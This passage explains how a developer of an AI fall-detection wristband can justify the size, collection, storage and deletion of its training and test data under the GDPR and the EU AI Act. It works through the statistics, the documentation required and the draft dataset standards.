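The company can calculate how many test falls it needs. If the band detects 45 of 50 falls, the company can be 95% confident that the band detects at least 80% of falls like these. The calculation treats the falls as independent, although some volunteers will fall more than once.

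The company recruits 300 people over 70 and randomly assigns half to training and half to testing. If each person falls about once every 1,000 days, each group of 150 has a fall about every seven days. The training group should reach 40 falls after 267 days and the test group 50 falls after 333 days. In the last four weeks, the test group's bands run the finished model and count its false alarms.

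Recruiting only people who have fallen recently would be faster, since they are more likely to fall again. The company rejects this because it would learn little from the test about customers who fall for the first time.

The company can monitor volunteers for a long time without keeping a large archive. The band stores the last seven days of signal, which takes less than 200 MB, and overwrites anything older. Each week, someone from the company phones the volunteers to ask whether they have fallen. If so, the band uploads ten minutes of signal around the fall. People may forget a fall, which would make the detection rate look too high, so the caller also asks about any hard impacts the band recorded.

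> We monitor the training group until it has recorded 40 falls and the test group until it has recorded 50, but neither for longer than 12 months. We will not test the model on any of the 50 falls until we have them all, because stopping early because the results looked good would exaggerate its performance. We rejected continuous upload because we need only ten minutes of data around each fall.

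The 12-month limit matters because the falls may come more slowly than expected. If the test group had only 40 falls by then, the band would have to detect 37 of them to support the same claim.

### Groups, calibration, storage and deletion

The company settles its remaining choices with the pilot results and some arithmetic.

| Decision | Rejected alternative | Evidence | Entry in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
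| Groups | Taking volunteers as they come | People with a stick or walking frame had 20 false alarms a week, others 11 | "At least 60 of the 150 test volunteers use a stick or frame." |
| Calibration | A session for every buyer | Five guided minutes cut false alarms from 20 to 12 a week for this group, but only from 11 to 10 for others | "We offer calibration to wearers who often cancel alarms. The data stays on the band." |
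| Place of processing | Uploading all signals | The 300 volunteers will wear the band for about 2.2 million hours, and the company needs 0.18% of them | "The band runs the model. Customers' bands send alarms, not signals." |
| Deletion | Keeping everything for later models | The company can easily record everyday life again, but not real falls | "We delete everyday recordings once the model passes its test, and by 30 June 2028 at the latest. We delete fall recordings on 31 December 2031, or earlier if we withdraw the product." |

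Without the pulse channel, the company no longer has to check whether the band works on darker skin, so it does not need to record anyone's skin tone. Whether a volunteer uses a walking frame can still count as health data. The volunteers give explicit consent to the use of this data, so the company does not have to rely on Article 4a of the AI Act.

The data remain weak for volunteers who use a stick or frame. The 60 people in this group should have about 20 falls during the study. If the band detects 18 of them, the company can be confident only that the band detects at least 70% of the group's falls, which is below its target. To be confident that the band detects at least 80%, at the same detection rate, the company would need 50 falls, and so 150 volunteers, from this group. The company decides to describe the uncertainty in the instructions and monitor the group closely after sale.

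### Which documents carry the reasoning

The entries end up in three documents, each with a different legal basis.

| Document | What the law requires | What the company includes |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (GDPR, Article 35) | The processing and its purpose, its necessity and proportionality, the risks to people and the safeguards | Rejected alternatives, identifiability results, deletion dates |
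| Technical documentation (AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV) | The origin, selection, labelling and main characteristics of the data, and the test methods and results | Who took part, the split by person, the results on the 50 test falls |
| Monitoring plan (AI Act, Article 72) | How the provider will collect and analyse data on performance after sale | Missed falls, false alarms for each group, limits that trigger action |

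The company starts by writing an impact assessment before the pilot, and revises it when the results are in. The GDPR requires an assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, and a study that monitors hundreds of older people for months almost certainly meets that test. If the risk were still high despite the safeguards, the company would have to consult the data protection authority before starting.

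The technical documentation must be ready before the band goes on sale. Because the band is a medical device, the company can prepare one set of technical documentation for both the AI Act and medical device law. The figures should match across all three documents. A regulator would have good reason to be suspicious if the impact assessment justified the dataset with a target of 80% and the technical documentation used a different target.

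The monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation, raises a problem for data minimisation. With 10,000 customers, the company can expect about ten falls a day, so its customers would have more falls in one week than the test volunteers had in 11 months. But the AI Act does not allow the company to test a high-risk system on a few falls, start selling it and learn the rest from customers, because the Act defines testing data as data used to confirm a system's performance before it goes on the market.

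The duty to monitor does not entitle the company to every customer's signals either. The Act defines post-market monitoring as reviewing experience with a system to identify any need for corrective or preventive action. The company can do most of this with counts of cancelled alarms, which the band can report, and of missed falls, which customers can report in the app. It collects the signal around a missed fall only if the customer agrees to send it.

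> Every three months, we will compare false alarms and reported missed falls for customers who use a stick or frame and those who don't. We will investigate if either group has more than seven false alarms a week, or if reports suggest that we detect fewer than 80% of its falls. We rejected routine upload of signals because we can use the counts to find where a problem is.

The company also needs a procedure for handling serious incidents, which under the Act include a malfunction that indirectly leads to someone's death or to serious harm to their health. If the band misses a fall and its wearer lies on the floor for a day, the company may well have to report it.

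It does not need the AI Act's separate fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that certain organisations that use high-risk systems must carry out this assessment, and that the Commission has published a draft questionnaire for it.

### What the dataset standards say about quantity

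A technical standard could spare the company some of this reasoning if it specified how much data is enough. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18284, on dataset quality and governance, and prEN 18283, on bias. In February 2026, the drafters aimed to send both to the Commission by 15 June, before a public consultation, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed both as under development. EN 18286, a standard on quality management, had been published by then.

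The dataset standard seems unlikely to set a minimum number of people or hours. According to the scope published in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, it defines metrics and methods for assessing whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct. It applies to any kind of data and any AI technology, and a single minimum could hardly suit both fall detectors and language models. The draft is confidential, but Davenport's slides in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* list the main headings of a June 2025 version, and none concerns quantity. The section on retiring a dataset could support the company's deletion dates, and the section on the independence of test data could support its split by person.

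The existing international standards also leave the amount of data to the developer. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024) covers data quality measures and how to report them. Its *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024) covers quality management and explicitly does not define detailed methods or metrics. Markovic's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (2026) reports that ETSI, another European standards body, has published 18 metrics for data quality in AI.

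The company can use any of these to organise its documents, but following them does not yet give it a legal advantage. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews each finished standard against the AI Act. Companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the Act only if the Commission then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. That presumption would cover the AI Act's requirements, but not data minimisation under the GDPR.

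### How a second developer could defend three times as many falls

Suppose a competitor develops a band with the same sensors, model and pilot results, and sells it to people who live alone and have no help button. Its medical advisers want proof that the band detects at least 85% of falls. The table shows how many test falls a developer needs to prove different minimum detection rates if the band detects 90% of the falls in the test.

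| Minimum to prove | Test falls | Days of monitoring | Test volunteers, for 333 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 20,000 | 60 |
| 80% | 50 | 50,000 | 150 |
| 85% | 150 | 150,000 | 450 |

The competitor needs 300 more volunteers than the first company only because it chose 85% instead of 80%. The extra recordings let it make a stronger claim about the band but do not improve the band itself, which detects nine falls in ten in either test.

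Both developers can defend their numbers. The first can argue that, because its customers have a help button, it should not monitor another 300 older people for most of a year to prove a slightly higher detection rate. The competitor can reply that its customers may have no other way to get help, so a weaker guarantee would not serve the purpose. A regulator who wanted to challenge either dataset would have to question the minimum detection rate, because it determines the number of volunteers.
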